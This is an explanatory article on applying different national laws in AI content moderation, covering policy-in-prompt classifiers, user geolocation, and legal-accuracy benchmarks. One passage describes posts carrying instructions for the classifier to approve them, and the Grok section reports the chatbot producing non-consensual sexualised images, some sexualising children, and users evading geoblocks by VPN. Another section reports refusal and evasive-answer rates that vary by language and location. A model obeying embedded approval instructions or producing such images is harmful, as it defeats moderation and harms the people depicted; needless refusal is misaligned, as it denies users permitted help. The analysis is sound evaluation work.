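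The comparison also depends on how harmful a missed item is. If one miss does as much harm as ten wrongful blocks, the laxer rule does harm equal to 3,000 wrongful blocks, A's rule 2,700 and country rules 285. Country rules do the least harm if a miss is equivalent to between about 0.5 and 171 wrongful blocks. Somebody might well judge that missing an intimate image posted without consent is worse than 171 wrongful blocks, which would justify the strictest rule for that category.

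A company with most of its users in the strict country makes fewer errors by applying the strict rule to everyone. If A received 900,000 of the million items, applying A's rule everywhere would wrongly block only 300, while applying the laxer rule everywhere would miss 2,700.

A strictest-rule policy blocks much more lawful content as more countries are added. If ten countries of equal size all forbid the same 0.2% of items, and each also forbids a different 0.3%, a policy that combined all ten laws would block 3.2% of items, or 32,000 a day. Only 5,000 of those would be unlawful where the platform showed them.

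Real classifiers make mistakes under every policy. For defamation, where the truth is often unknown, those mistakes could easily exceed the differences in the table. Most defamation is better left to notices, and software can then look for copies of claims that a court has prohibited in a particular country. Copyright terms are much better suited to country-specific automation, because a platform can look up when *Nineteen Eighty-Four* enters the public domain in each country. For privacy, a platform's own rule can cover home addresses and bank logins, with country rules for old convictions and successful erasure requests.

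### Four ways to build country rules

The most direct design is a separate model for each country, trained on examples annotators have labelled under that country's law. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reads a written policy. But if defamation, copyright and privacy each needed 20,000 examples per country, the 27 EU countries would need 1.62 million labels. A change in the law could also mean relabelling the examples and retraining the model, so this design suits a few large markets at most.

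Another design shares one model between countries and adds a small module for each. As with the defamation labels, the shared model records the post's content, and each country's module turns that record into a decision, using either handwritten rules or a small trained component. But a module can use only what the shared model records. If the shared model doesn't record whether the person accused is dead, the German module can't apply Germany's law on disparaging a dead person's memory.

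An operator can switch a policy-in-prompt classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard from Californian to Japanese privacy law by replacing a few paragraphs of the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where a good, explainable label matters more than speed. Contested legal categories often fit that description. Operators can also rewrite the category descriptions in Llama Guard 4's prompt, but Meta optimised the model for English text, which limits its use for posts in German or Japanese.

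In its internal tests, OpenAI gave the classifiers several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of items and the smaller one for 43.6%, slightly better than the 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right for only 48% of items. Still, the results suggest that an operator should test one country's rule at a time before putting thirty into the same prompt. The gpt-oss-safeguard models date from October 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

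The design has two practical weaknesses. First, a post can include instructions for the classifier to approve it. When OpenAI tested a similar trick in a chat setting, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, but these figures don't measure classification. Second, running a model that reads a policy for every item is slow and expensive. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select items for closer review, and sometimes runs the slower model in the background, where it can still intervene. With country rules, the first filter has to be at least as broad as the strictest rule, because items it clears never reach the model that applies the local law.

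Language models can also write the rules, as in the prototype chat moderator that Fillies, Mitsikas and colleagues describe in *Scalable, Context-Aware NLP Moderation for Child Safety*. When somebody from a new country joins the chat, one model lists the relevant laws and another turns them into rules in a logic programming language. Each rule links one or two tags from a fixed list to a place and a statute. One Californian rule, for example, applies only when a message contains both an extremist symbol and a symbolic threat. A third model tags each message, and ordinary software checks the tags against the rules.

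Fillies and colleagues tested the system on 134 harmless messages and 158 toxic posts, 24 of which annotators had judged punishable under EU hate speech law. It caught all 24, but only 14.3% of the items it flagged as punishable were. Those figures imply that it flagged 168 items, made up of all 158 toxic posts and about ten harmless messages. The generated rules therefore did not separate illegal speech from other toxic speech. Fillies and colleagues defend some excess caution in a system for children.

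One rule printed in the paper treats content about a "dangerous conspiracy" as illegal in the United States if it also involves a certain kind of threat, and cites the statute on criminal conspiracies. The tag appears beside "panic-inducing claims" and seems to mean conspiracy theories, so the model may have just matched the word "conspiracy". A newer model might avoid that mistake, but it would still have trouble with defamation and copyright, because the list of tags has only one for each. A rule built on a single "defamation" tag can't account for whether the claim is true or who has to prove it.

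### A British offence as ordered questions

Most of these designs work better if somebody first breaks the law into questions. Ofcom does this for British criminal offences, asking first about conduct, then state of mind, and finally any defence. It summarises the false communications offence as sending a message that conveys information the sender knows is false, intending to cause the likely audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm, without a reasonable excuse. The table splits that summary into questions in the same order.

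| Question | Part of the test | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the message state something as fact? | Conduct | The text |
| 2. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that it is false? | Conduct | A judgment, an official record or evidence from the person named |
| 3. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that the sender knew? | State of mind | An admission or earlier messages |
| 4. Are there reasonable grounds to infer that the sender meant to cause the likely audience that kind of harm? | State of mind | The wording, the audience or a series of messages |
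| 5. Are there reasonable grounds to infer a reasonable excuse? | Defence | The context or the sender's appeal |

A "no" to any of questions 1 to 4 means the post is not illegal under this offence, so the platform can stop there. If it reaches question 5, it must treat the post as illegal unless the answer is "yes".

The customer's post calling Anna Keller a fraud makes a factual claim, so the answer to question 1 is "yes". If Keller merely denies the accusation, the platform has no reasonable grounds to infer that it is false and can stop at question 2. English libel law would resolve the same uncertainty against the customer, so a single "English" rule for both laws would be wrong. If Keller sent a British judgment in her favour, it would bind the platform, but the customer may still have believed the accusation when posting it. Keller's loss of bookings is also not psychological or physical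 harm to the people who read the post.

Ofcom also tells companies what to assume when certain facts are missing. For extreme pornography, a platform can infer the required state of mind from the act of posting. If a user reports that the acts shown were non-consensual, the platform should accept this unless there is evidence against it. These defaults are especially useful to classifier developers, because without them the classifier's output on these points would be a guess.

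Besides ordered questions, the regulator's guidance uses a checklist designed for the police to identify ads posted by somebody who controls a sex worker for gain. Its 26 indicators are worth one to three points each, and 30 points out of a possible 44 are enough to infer illegality unless other evidence contradicts it. Software can add up the points easily, but poor spelling counts for a point, and the guidance warns that independent sex workers may show the same signs. The total also doesn't show which part of the offence is in doubt, so an advertiser who wants to appeal has little to contest.

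### Local versions of ChatGPT

For chatbots, a country-specific policy can change what an answer says, as well as whether the user sees it. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out how far OpenAI will adapt its models to a country. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum, and exploring pilots elsewhere.

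Under the policy, localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds. Some limits apply wherever OpenAI's models are deployed, including a ban on using them for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

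Telling users about omissions is much better than silently changing an answer. This is easy for copyright, because a chatbot can say that it left out the lyrics because they are copyrighted. For privacy, the explanation may disclose the information it is meant to protect. If a user in Tokyo asks about the shopkeeper and ChatGPT replies that it has omitted a criminal conviction under Japanese privacy law, the user has learned the main fact. An operator could show the same general notice with every answer about a private individual, but that would tell users little about the type of information removed.

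The promises about facts and omissions cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. A company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models would have to make similar promises itself. The policy gives no example of a law that OpenAI would refuse to follow, so it is hard to predict what OpenAI would do if a government demanded that it remove accurate criticism.

### Upkeep, inconsistent readings and repressive laws

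Covering three categories in 30 countries takes 90 rules. Reviewing each rule twice a year would mean 180 legal reviews, plus tests that a change for India hasn't altered the results for Germany. A small company can't do this well, and an outdated country rule may be worse than a sensible house rule. Grouping countries reduces the work. England, Germany, Japan and India all generally make the publisher prove a damaging accusation, so their defamation rules can share a starting point, with local exceptions added. Language models can look for legal changes and draft new wording, but Fillies and colleagues still consider human oversight and formal legal checks necessary.

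Even an up-to-date rule is of limited use if the model applies it differently from one post to the next. This problem may be worse in some languages. On a general knowledge test that OpenAI used to compare languages, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba at the highest reasoning setting. The test doesn't measure classification, but the gap is a good reason for developers to check the same rule in every language the platform serves. The model also writes out its reasoning, but a platform shouldn't send this text to users as the legal reason for a removal. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

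People also interpret rules inconsistently. German courts disagreed for years about whether sampling two seconds of a Kraftwerk recording was lawful. Ordered questions at least make disagreements easier to find. If two runs of a model reach different results on the Keller post, the developer can see whether the runs differed on what Keller was accused of or on what the customer knew, which a single "unlawful" score wouldn't show.

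The most serious objection to country-specific systems is that they make censorship easy. When a classifier's policy is written in its prompt, the company can enforce a government's new speech offence by adding a paragraph, so it can no longer say that it has no practical way to do so. But if the company refuses all local rules, the government may block the whole service, and its citizens would lose everything else on it. Applying the strictest rule worldwide would be worse than either, because it would enforce the repressive law on users everywhere.

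A company can reduce the danger by deciding which laws it will enforce before it writes any rules. The Digital Services Act is a partial model because it recognizes a national law only if that law complies with EU law. A company could require local laws to be compatible with international human rights law, though its own lawyers would then be judging foreign legislatures. It can also treat obeying a specific order differently from searching for violations. For example, if a valid court order names a post under Thailand's law on insulting the king, the company might withhold that post from users in Thailand and tell them why, but refuse to build a classifier to find similar posts.

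## Locating the user and limiting the block to the right territory

A service with separate rules for Japan and California has to decide which rule to apply to each request. It can't observe where a person is, so it infers their location from their connection, account and device.

| Signal | What it indicates | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | Where the connection enters the internet | VPNs, company networks and roaming phones can connect through another country |
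| Account country | Where the user claimed to live when signing up | The user has moved, or never told the truth |
| Billing | Which country issued the bank card | Free users have no card on file, and emigrants often keep an old one |
| Device settings | Time zone, regional format and, with permission, satellite position | Travellers leave old settings in place, and anyone can change them |
| Language | Which language the user prefers | Many countries share a language, and migrants bring theirs with them |

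A user's network address is usually the best guide to whether a block should apply, because most content laws protect people who are in a territory, regardless of their nationality or where their bank card was issued. Companies look up the address in a database that matches address ranges to places. These databases identify countries better than regions, which matters to a service that has to tell California from Nevada. A developer who sells a guard model through an API sees the address of the customer's server instead of the user's. If a newspaper in Osaka runs its chatbot on a server in Virginia, every reader will seem to be in the United States unless the newspaper passes on each reader's country.

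### When the signals conflict

Suppose a request comes from a Tokyo IP address, but the account and bank card are American and the phone is set to Los Angeles time. The user may be an American visiting Tokyo, or an American at home using a VPN. If the IP address belongs to a known VPN service, it is weak evidence of location, and the service should probably rely on the account and card instead. Otherwise the service should apply the Japanese rule and hide the post about the shopkeeper's conviction, even if the same user could read it in Los Angeles last week.

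VPNs make apparent user locations least reliable in small countries. A hypothetical service has 10,000 users in a small country and 990,000 elsewhere. If 1% of the users elsewhere connect through a VPN server in that country, 9,900 of the 19,900 users who appear to be there are somewhere else.

When a reader's location is uncertain, the default should depend on which mistake does more harm. If a court has ordered a platform to hide an intimate image, one credible signal that the reader is in the court's country is enough to block it. For a disputed restaurant review, the platform could wait to block until the network address and at least one other signal agree on the reader's location.

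The reader's location determines who should not see a post, but not whose law the post breaks. The shopkeeper's home in Osaka ties his claim to Japanese law, and the platform will normally learn his location from his complaint, since the post may not mention it. The author's location matters for some orders, such as the Delhi High Court's, which applied worldwide only to copies uploaded from India. A platform therefore needs separate location fields for the author, the subject and the reader. With a chatbot, the person asking is the reader, and there may be no human author to locate.

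### Why language should not choose the law

Chatbots tend to treat the language of a question as a clue to the country, as Wang and Suresh found in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026). They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. Each prompt had an English and a Mandarin Chinese version. Four American and three Chinese models answered all of them under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer.

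This produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country whose rules it relied on, without knowing which model had written it. Answers that compared countries or stayed general had their own labels. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first annotator on 125.

| Added instruction | English prompts answered under US rules | Chinese prompts answered under Chinese rules |
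|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

The first two rows combine figures that Wang and Suresh give separately for American and Chinese models. Telling the models to give a single answer tripled the share of English prompts answered with American rules but made little difference for Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, most answers in English compared several countries or explained general principles. All seven models showed the same pattern, so the developer's nationality does not explain it. When the American models had to give one answer to a Chinese prompt, they never applied American rules.

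A service should not choose which law to apply by the user's language. A Chinese speaker in San Francisco would get the wrong rules, and so would most of the world's English speakers. Wang and Suresh mention a Canadian magazine's report of accountants correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. If half of a service's English-speaking users live outside the United States, treating them all as American assigns half of them to the wrong country. In the earlier comparison of policies, country-specific rules lost their advantage when the platform misplaced only 10% of users.

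The study covers only two languages, and its prompts are shorter and vaguer than most real questions. Differences in translation or hidden instructions from the providers may also have contributed to the results. The study tested answers to questions about public services, not classifiers, but a policy-in-prompt classifier instructed to flag "anything unlawful" might well rely on similar assumptions, so the prompt should name the country.

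Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or state at the start of the answer which country it assumes. They acknowledge that frequent questions would be tiresome. Asking works best when the user benefits from telling the truth, as with questions about taxes or tenancy, and works badly when an honest answer would block something the user wants, such as song lyrics.

### What varies between countries

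A larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), varied the user's location as well as the language. It collected over 700,000 answers from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects. The prompts were in 13 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately), and the researchers reached the online models through VPN servers in 12 countries. They used software to count outright refusals and "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and missing information.

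The combined rate was highest from Russia, at 33.0%, against an average of 29.8%. It varied more by language, from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu. Models could differ far more. On statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or softened 54.4% of its answers, and GPT-4.1 6.9%. In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that location has a small impact, language a large one, and the content of the query and the choice of model the largest.

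These differences don't show that any company was applying national law. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable from Russia, so the Russian rate comes from DeepSeek, Claude and Grok alone. Claude had the highest overall rate of any model and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the mix of models could account for Russia's position. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted over half of its answers about German politics when the request came from India, compared with about 35% when it came from Germany and 29% from Brazil. German law can hardly explain why the rate was highest for requests from India. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the Zulu result may reflect sparse training data.

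The definition of soft moderation adds to the difficulty because it included an answer that strongly disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people, which is very different from withholding unlawful content. The researchers also could not afford to repeat each query several times, so some of the variation may be chance.

A test of whether a chatbot follows local law should use content whose legal status is known and differs between countries. A researcher could ask for the first chapter of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in English, 50 times from London and 50 times from New York. A filter that followed copyright law would supply it in London and refuse in New York. It would do the opposite with Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage*. A filter that refused both books in both cities would be applying the provider's own rule.

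### Withholding by country and telling the user why

Geoblocking means withholding content only from users who appear to be in a given territory. Its bluntest form blocks the whole service there. When Lipphardt and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's models were unavailable from China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, and only DeepSeek answered from all 12 countries. Ofcom reports that some high-risk sites are no longer available to British IP addresses.

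A platform can also withhold a single post or account. Twitter introduced this option in 2012 and first used it that October to hide a banned neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany. The block has to cover every route to the item, including search results, notifications and copies embedded in other websites. Chatbot operators who store answers for reuse also have to store the country each answer was filtered for, or a user in Japan may receive one cleared for the United States.

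A chatbot can refuse part of an answer. If a user in New York asks for the plot and first chapter of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the chatbot can summarise the plot and omit the chapter. This requires a guard model that labels each passage or claim, because a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which sentences to leave out. The chatbot can then write a new answer, which the guard model checks again. Partial refusal is riskier for defamation. If a chatbot describes Keller Travel but omits the accusation of fraud, the user may see only the good reviews and conclude that nobody has complained.

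The notice should therefore make clear that something is missing, as OpenAI has promised to do when the law requires ChatGPT to omit something. Ideally, it would also name the country and the law, state whether a court or the company made the decision, and explain how to object. Since 2016, websites have had a standard status code, 451, for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons. A notice can also let users correct their location. Twitter's early system let users do this in their account settings, which helped people it had placed in the wrong country but also made the block easy to evade.

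### Grok's sexualised images

X tried a territorial block in January 2026, after users had spent weeks asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The non-profit AI Forensics examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account on X generated around the new year and found that about half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Some of Grok's images sexualised children.

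On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users. It said it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement Connor quotes. Press reports did not always distinguish the two measures. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* applies the territorial limit to editing, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide ban on editing and a territorial ban on generating, which is closer to X's wording.

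The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the jurisdictions as unspecified, although TechSpot names the UK as one of them. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell whether a picture that Grok generates in Spain, for example, means that the block failed or that X decided Spanish law allows it. The rule as worded also ignores consent, which the British offence of sharing intimate images depends on. It would stop a London swimwear designer from generating a picture of herself in her own bikini.

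By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the Grok account's images in AI Forensics' data showed people in minimal clothing. That low share can't be attributed to the geoblock, because X had already restricted image editing for some users before the announcement.

Users could still get such images elsewhere. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app produced much more explicit images than X did, including full nudity. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. LBC reports that when Guardian journalists asked Grok Imagine, the separate image and video tool, to put clothed women in bikinis, it made videos of the women undressing.

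Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, claiming that the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, The Independent reports. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

One successful request came from a reporter in London, but The Independent does not say which version of Grok the reporter used or how results differed between the two countries. The figures are strong evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak, but much poorer evidence about whether the geoblock worked. TechSpot, however, cites tests by The Verge in which image editing still worked in the UK.

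Grok also rarely explained its refusals. Of the 24 requests that failed in the Reuters tests, only seven produced a message saying the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok did not respond, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people. The UK refusal message that TechSpot reproduces gives no legal reason either, so a user could not tell whether the cause was a law, a company rule or a malfunction.

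Users can get around the block with a VPN, as Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) points out. A more basic weakness is that the block depends on where the user is, while the person harmed is the one in the photograph. A user in a country without such a law could digitally undress a woman in Manchester without a VPN. If the user then posted the picture on X, the platform would have to keep it from British users, but the image would already exist and could spread elsewhere. For images like these, a worldwide ban protects people much better and blocks little lawful speech, at least if it allows images made with the consent of the person shown.

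Regulators have not yet decided whether X did enough. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and called the new measures "a welcome development" three days later. It also explained that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people abroad can see, which supports geoblocking in principle. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, without reaching a finding. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X's announcement.

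The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that all three variants of Grok are part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered them in its risk assessments. X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual reports. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the week of 3 December. The ban targets the tools as well as the images, so a block that covers Grok on X but not Grok's website would be harder to defend in Europe.

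### Models that users download

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company that uses them to run a chatbot for its own customers becomes the operator and can locate those customers in the usual ways. If someone runs the model on their own laptop, no operator sees a network address, an account or a payment. Any restriction the developer trained into the model applies in every country, and the user can remove any separate guard model.

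Downloaded models have built-in assumptions about jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh ran three of their seven models on their own machines, where no provider could add hidden instructions, and found the same pattern. Across all conditions, Llama 3.1 8B used American rules in 49.4% of its answers to English prompts and 2.2% of its answers to Chinese prompts.

Some restrictions may apply only to a model's online service and not to downloaded copies. Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online model with a downloaded copy on statements about religion in China. The online version refused or softened 41.4% of its answers, and the copy about 24%. Across all subjects, the gap in soft moderation was smaller, at 26.8% online and 23.2% for the copy. The paper's abstract says the copy had the higher overall rate, so this difference needs checking before anyone relies on it.

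Telling a downloaded model where the user is may not be enough. Lipphardt and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5 and found no significant change in how often it restricted answers. That result covers one model, which was given a location but no local rule to apply. A developer could instead supply a policy-in-prompt classifier with a file of rules for each country, and have whoever installs it choose the file. The files would go out of date as courts ruled and copyrights expired. They also could not include the confidential list of successful erasure requests.

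A licence can set territorial limits on paper. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models, which read images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. The restriction doesn't apply to users of products built on those models. A European developer should check whether it also rules out Llama Guard 4. Website operators can block downloads by network address, but they can't recall copies that people have already shared. Those copies could become a serious problem in Germany if the GEMA ruling against the model itself is upheld on appeal.

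National rules can apply again when the user publishes something. The law firm Katten explains that AI-generated material shared on a social media platform counts as user-generated content under the UK's Online Safety Act. The platform can check it like any other post and withhold it from readers in countries where it is unlawful.

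## Measuring errors country by country

A service that applies different rules in different countries needs a separate error rate for each country, because an average can hide complete failure in one of them. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, trained language models to predict in which of five countries Twitter had withheld a post. The smallest model scored 70.7 out of 100 overall. It scored about 78 for Germany and France and 74 for Turkey, but 0.6 for India and zero for Russia. The data contained far fewer Indian and Russian posts, so they hardly affected the average.

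### A label for each country

Each item in a test set for country-specific rules needs a label for every jurisdiction, the date of the law behind each label, and the facts the label depends on. The customer's post calling Anna Keller a fraud has no correct label until somebody specifies what the customer can prove. A developer can write several versions of the facts for the same post and ask lawyers in each country to label each version.

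Besides "lawful" and "unlawful", the test set needs two more labels: "disputed", for items on which lawyers with the same facts reach different conclusions, and "not enough facts", for items they agree can't be judged from the facts available. A search step may help find missing facts, but it won't settle a dispute about the law.

Some of the most useful test items are near-identical pairs that differ in one legal element.

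| Change to the item | Where the label should change | Where it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper with the old conviction is now a council candidate | Japan, probably to lawful | California, lawful in both versions |
| The customer who called Keller a fraud now has proof | England and Germany, to lawful | United States, lawful in both versions |
| The person uploading a new recording now has a licence | Everywhere, to lawful | Nowhere |
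| A call to wipe out an ethnic group names a minority instead of the German majority | Germany, probably to unlawful | United States, probably lawful in both versions |

The last pair builds on a post that von Cossel (2026) analyses in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*. The post called for the extermination of "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, can protect majorities, but only if a post is capable of disturbing the public peace. In von Cossel's analysis, this post fails that test because the majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion.

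A classifier that reacts only to hostile language will flag both versions in a pair and get one of them right. Classifiers should therefore get credit for a pair only if both answers are correct. Pairs are artificial, though, so they can't show how often a classifier makes mistakes on ordinary posts.

### Who supplies the labels

| Source of labels | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings | A judge has heard the evidence | They cover only disputes that reached court, and a model may have read them in training |
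| Panels of local lawyers | They can label ordinary posts and invented pairs | They predict what a court would decide, and they are expensive |
| Lay annotators with a legal questionnaire | They can label thousands of items | Their labels inherit every simplification in the questionnaire |
| Cases written by a language model | They can cover every rule in a statute | The cases may be unrealistic or have the wrong label |
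| Past removals | Platforms have made millions of them | They record what a platform did, including its mistakes |

A reasonable design would have three lawyers per country separately label the same random sample of the service's own content, and would use court rulings to check the lawyers' judgment. Comparing their labels would show how often the lawyers disagree. A classifier can't reasonably be expected to agree with one lawyer more often than the other two do.

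If a classifier's true recall is about 90%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 unlawful items. Three categories in 30 countries would take 12,600 items, or 37,800 opinions if a panel of three reviews each item. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 lawful items per rule, with none wrongly flagged. Most companies could do this much testing only for their largest markets.

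### Tests based on German criminal law

The published tests closest to measuring legal accuracy concern German criminal law. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) used 3,263 German tweets from a research competition. About 13% were labeled as criminal insult or defamation under sections 185 to 187. The labels came from six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post targets a person or specific group, whether it is disparaging, and whether it states a fact or an opinion.

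Google's Gemma 4 26B did best of the four open models when given written instructions and examples. Its precision was 0.445 and its recall 0.740, so more than half its flags were wrong and it missed 26% of the criminal posts. The four models missed between 26% and 57% of these posts, each in its best configuration. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can help people prioritise posts for review but should not moderate alone.

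The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on how the prompt presented the law. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criminal and non-criminal posts, was 0.440 when the prompt gave only the section numbers and titles, and 0.716 when the model answered the six questions separately, with examples. But a simple program that copied the label of the tweet with the most similar wording scored 0.644, higher than most of the smaller models' results. The tweets may be so alike that many of the labels can be predicted from vocabulary.

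The test also largely avoids the hardest part of defamation, which is deciding whether a factual claim is true. The six-question scheme stops when a post makes such a claim, because a court would need evidence to decide. The competition allowed no "undecided" label, so Gnadt and colleagues treated undecided posts as not punishable. The claim that Keller takes deposits for holidays she never books would be labelled that way. The results are therefore better evidence about insults than about false accusations.

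Von Cossel's own test applied section 130(1) to 1,000 posts. Two paid lay annotators had answered questions on 15 legal elements for each post. He compared a short prompt, a long prompt explaining the law, and a logic tree. With the tree, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about each element, and ordinary software combines the answers. The table gives the results for Mistral Large, the model that was most precise when using the tree.

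| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Long prompt explaining the law | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Logic tree | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With prompts alone, the models flagged many posts that were offensive but lawful under section 130(1). Most of the models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection prohibits. The tree took a legal researcher seven or eight hours to build and refine, which is reasonable for an important rule. It didn't work well with every model. GPT-5 mini's recall fell to 0.14, because one wrong "no" on a required element clears the whole post. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group as well as a Max Planck institute, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable.

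Those figures exclude 132 posts on which the two annotators disagreed. A legal expert had labelled 102 posts from the dataset, including some of the harder ones, and on these Mistral Large's precision with the tree was only 0.53. Only nine of the 102 were unlawful, so each one missed lowers recall by 11 percentage points. Leaving out disagreements can make a classifier look considerably more accurate than it is. If one were right on 98% of the 868 agreed posts and half of the other 132, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be about 92%. Reporting results separately for agreed and disputed posts would be more informative than either figure.

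Scores for individual elements also help developers see which question to work on. The models in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), now long out of date, recognised incitement to violence fairly well, with an F1 of at least 0.71, but scored no more than 0.11 on incitement to hatred. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) found that models were cautious about calling a post prosecutable, so it isn't safe to assume that every model flags too much. Those models also often relied on their earlier training instead of the legal text they were given.

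### Guard models tested on regulations

*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 12,985 rules in 74 laws, standards and company policies. For each rule, a search agent using Grok 4.1 searched online for real cases and summarised them, producing 106,009 cases in total. The tested models had to classify each case as permitted or prohibited.

GLM-4.5, the best model, averaged a macro-F1 of 93.65% on major laws such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and 89.61% on the policies of companies such as X, Reddit and GitHub. Hu and colleagues suggest that the score is lower on policies because they change more often and applying them depends more on context. Another possible reason is that some of the policy cases fit their rules less well. Human reviewers scored the relevance of the Reddit cases at 82.6%, compared with 93.3% for the GDPR cases.

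Two guard models did very badly. Llama Guard 3 scored 28.16% and WildGuard, which came from an academic team, scored 38.41%. About 38% of the cases were permitted, so a program that answered "permitted" every time would score about 27.6% on the whole dataset. Llama Guard 3 was therefore probably permitting nearly every case. This is unsurprising, since its categories don't cover a hospital that reports a data breach late or a bank that skips an identity check. The result is good evidence against using a guard model to check regulatory compliance, but weak evidence about how it handles a post revealing someone's address.

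The high scores of the general-purpose models also call for some caution. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics checked 2,220 cases, but only for whether each case was relevant to its rule, not whether the label "permitted" or "prohibited" was correct. Some summaries may also give away the answer, such as one that says strict guidelines kept a border surveillance project clear of prohibited uses. A model with only three billion parameters scored 88.62%, ahead of Grok 4.1 at 85.60%, which would make sense if many cases were easy. The dataset covers privacy law in depth but includes no defamation or copyright statute.

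*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier benchmark of cases invented by the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. The model wrote one prohibited and one permitted case for each rule, for a total of 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. Llama Guard 3 was right about 48% of the time on both laws, compared with 50% for guessing.

DeepSeek-V3.1 classified only 59% of the AI Act cases and 64% of the GDPR cases correctly, although it had written them. Either many of the labels are wrong or the cases omit information needed to determine the right label. A model trained on half the cases reached 67% and 77% on the rest, but it may have learned patterns in DeepSeek's writing as well as some law. The reviewers, again doctoral students, rated the cases above 95% for relevance and coherence. A figure for "accuracy on the GDPR" therefore means very little unless the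 reader knows who wrote the cases and who checked the labels.

### Learning from past removals

The Twitter experiment measures how well models imitate Twitter's decisions to withhold posts. Yadav and colleagues collected English-language posts from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. After training, the two best models scored about 93, with results ranging from about 86 for Russia to 95 for France. Without training, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored about 53.

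A small model can be trained to predict which posts Twitter withheld, which a general-purpose model evidently can't do. But its predictions partly reflect who complained, which governments sent requests and what was in the news. A post that Twitter left up may have been unlawful but never reported. One post withheld in Turkey condemned the Iranian authorities over a Kurdish convert to Christianity. A classifier trained to reproduce that decision would score well whether or not Turkish law justified withholding the post.

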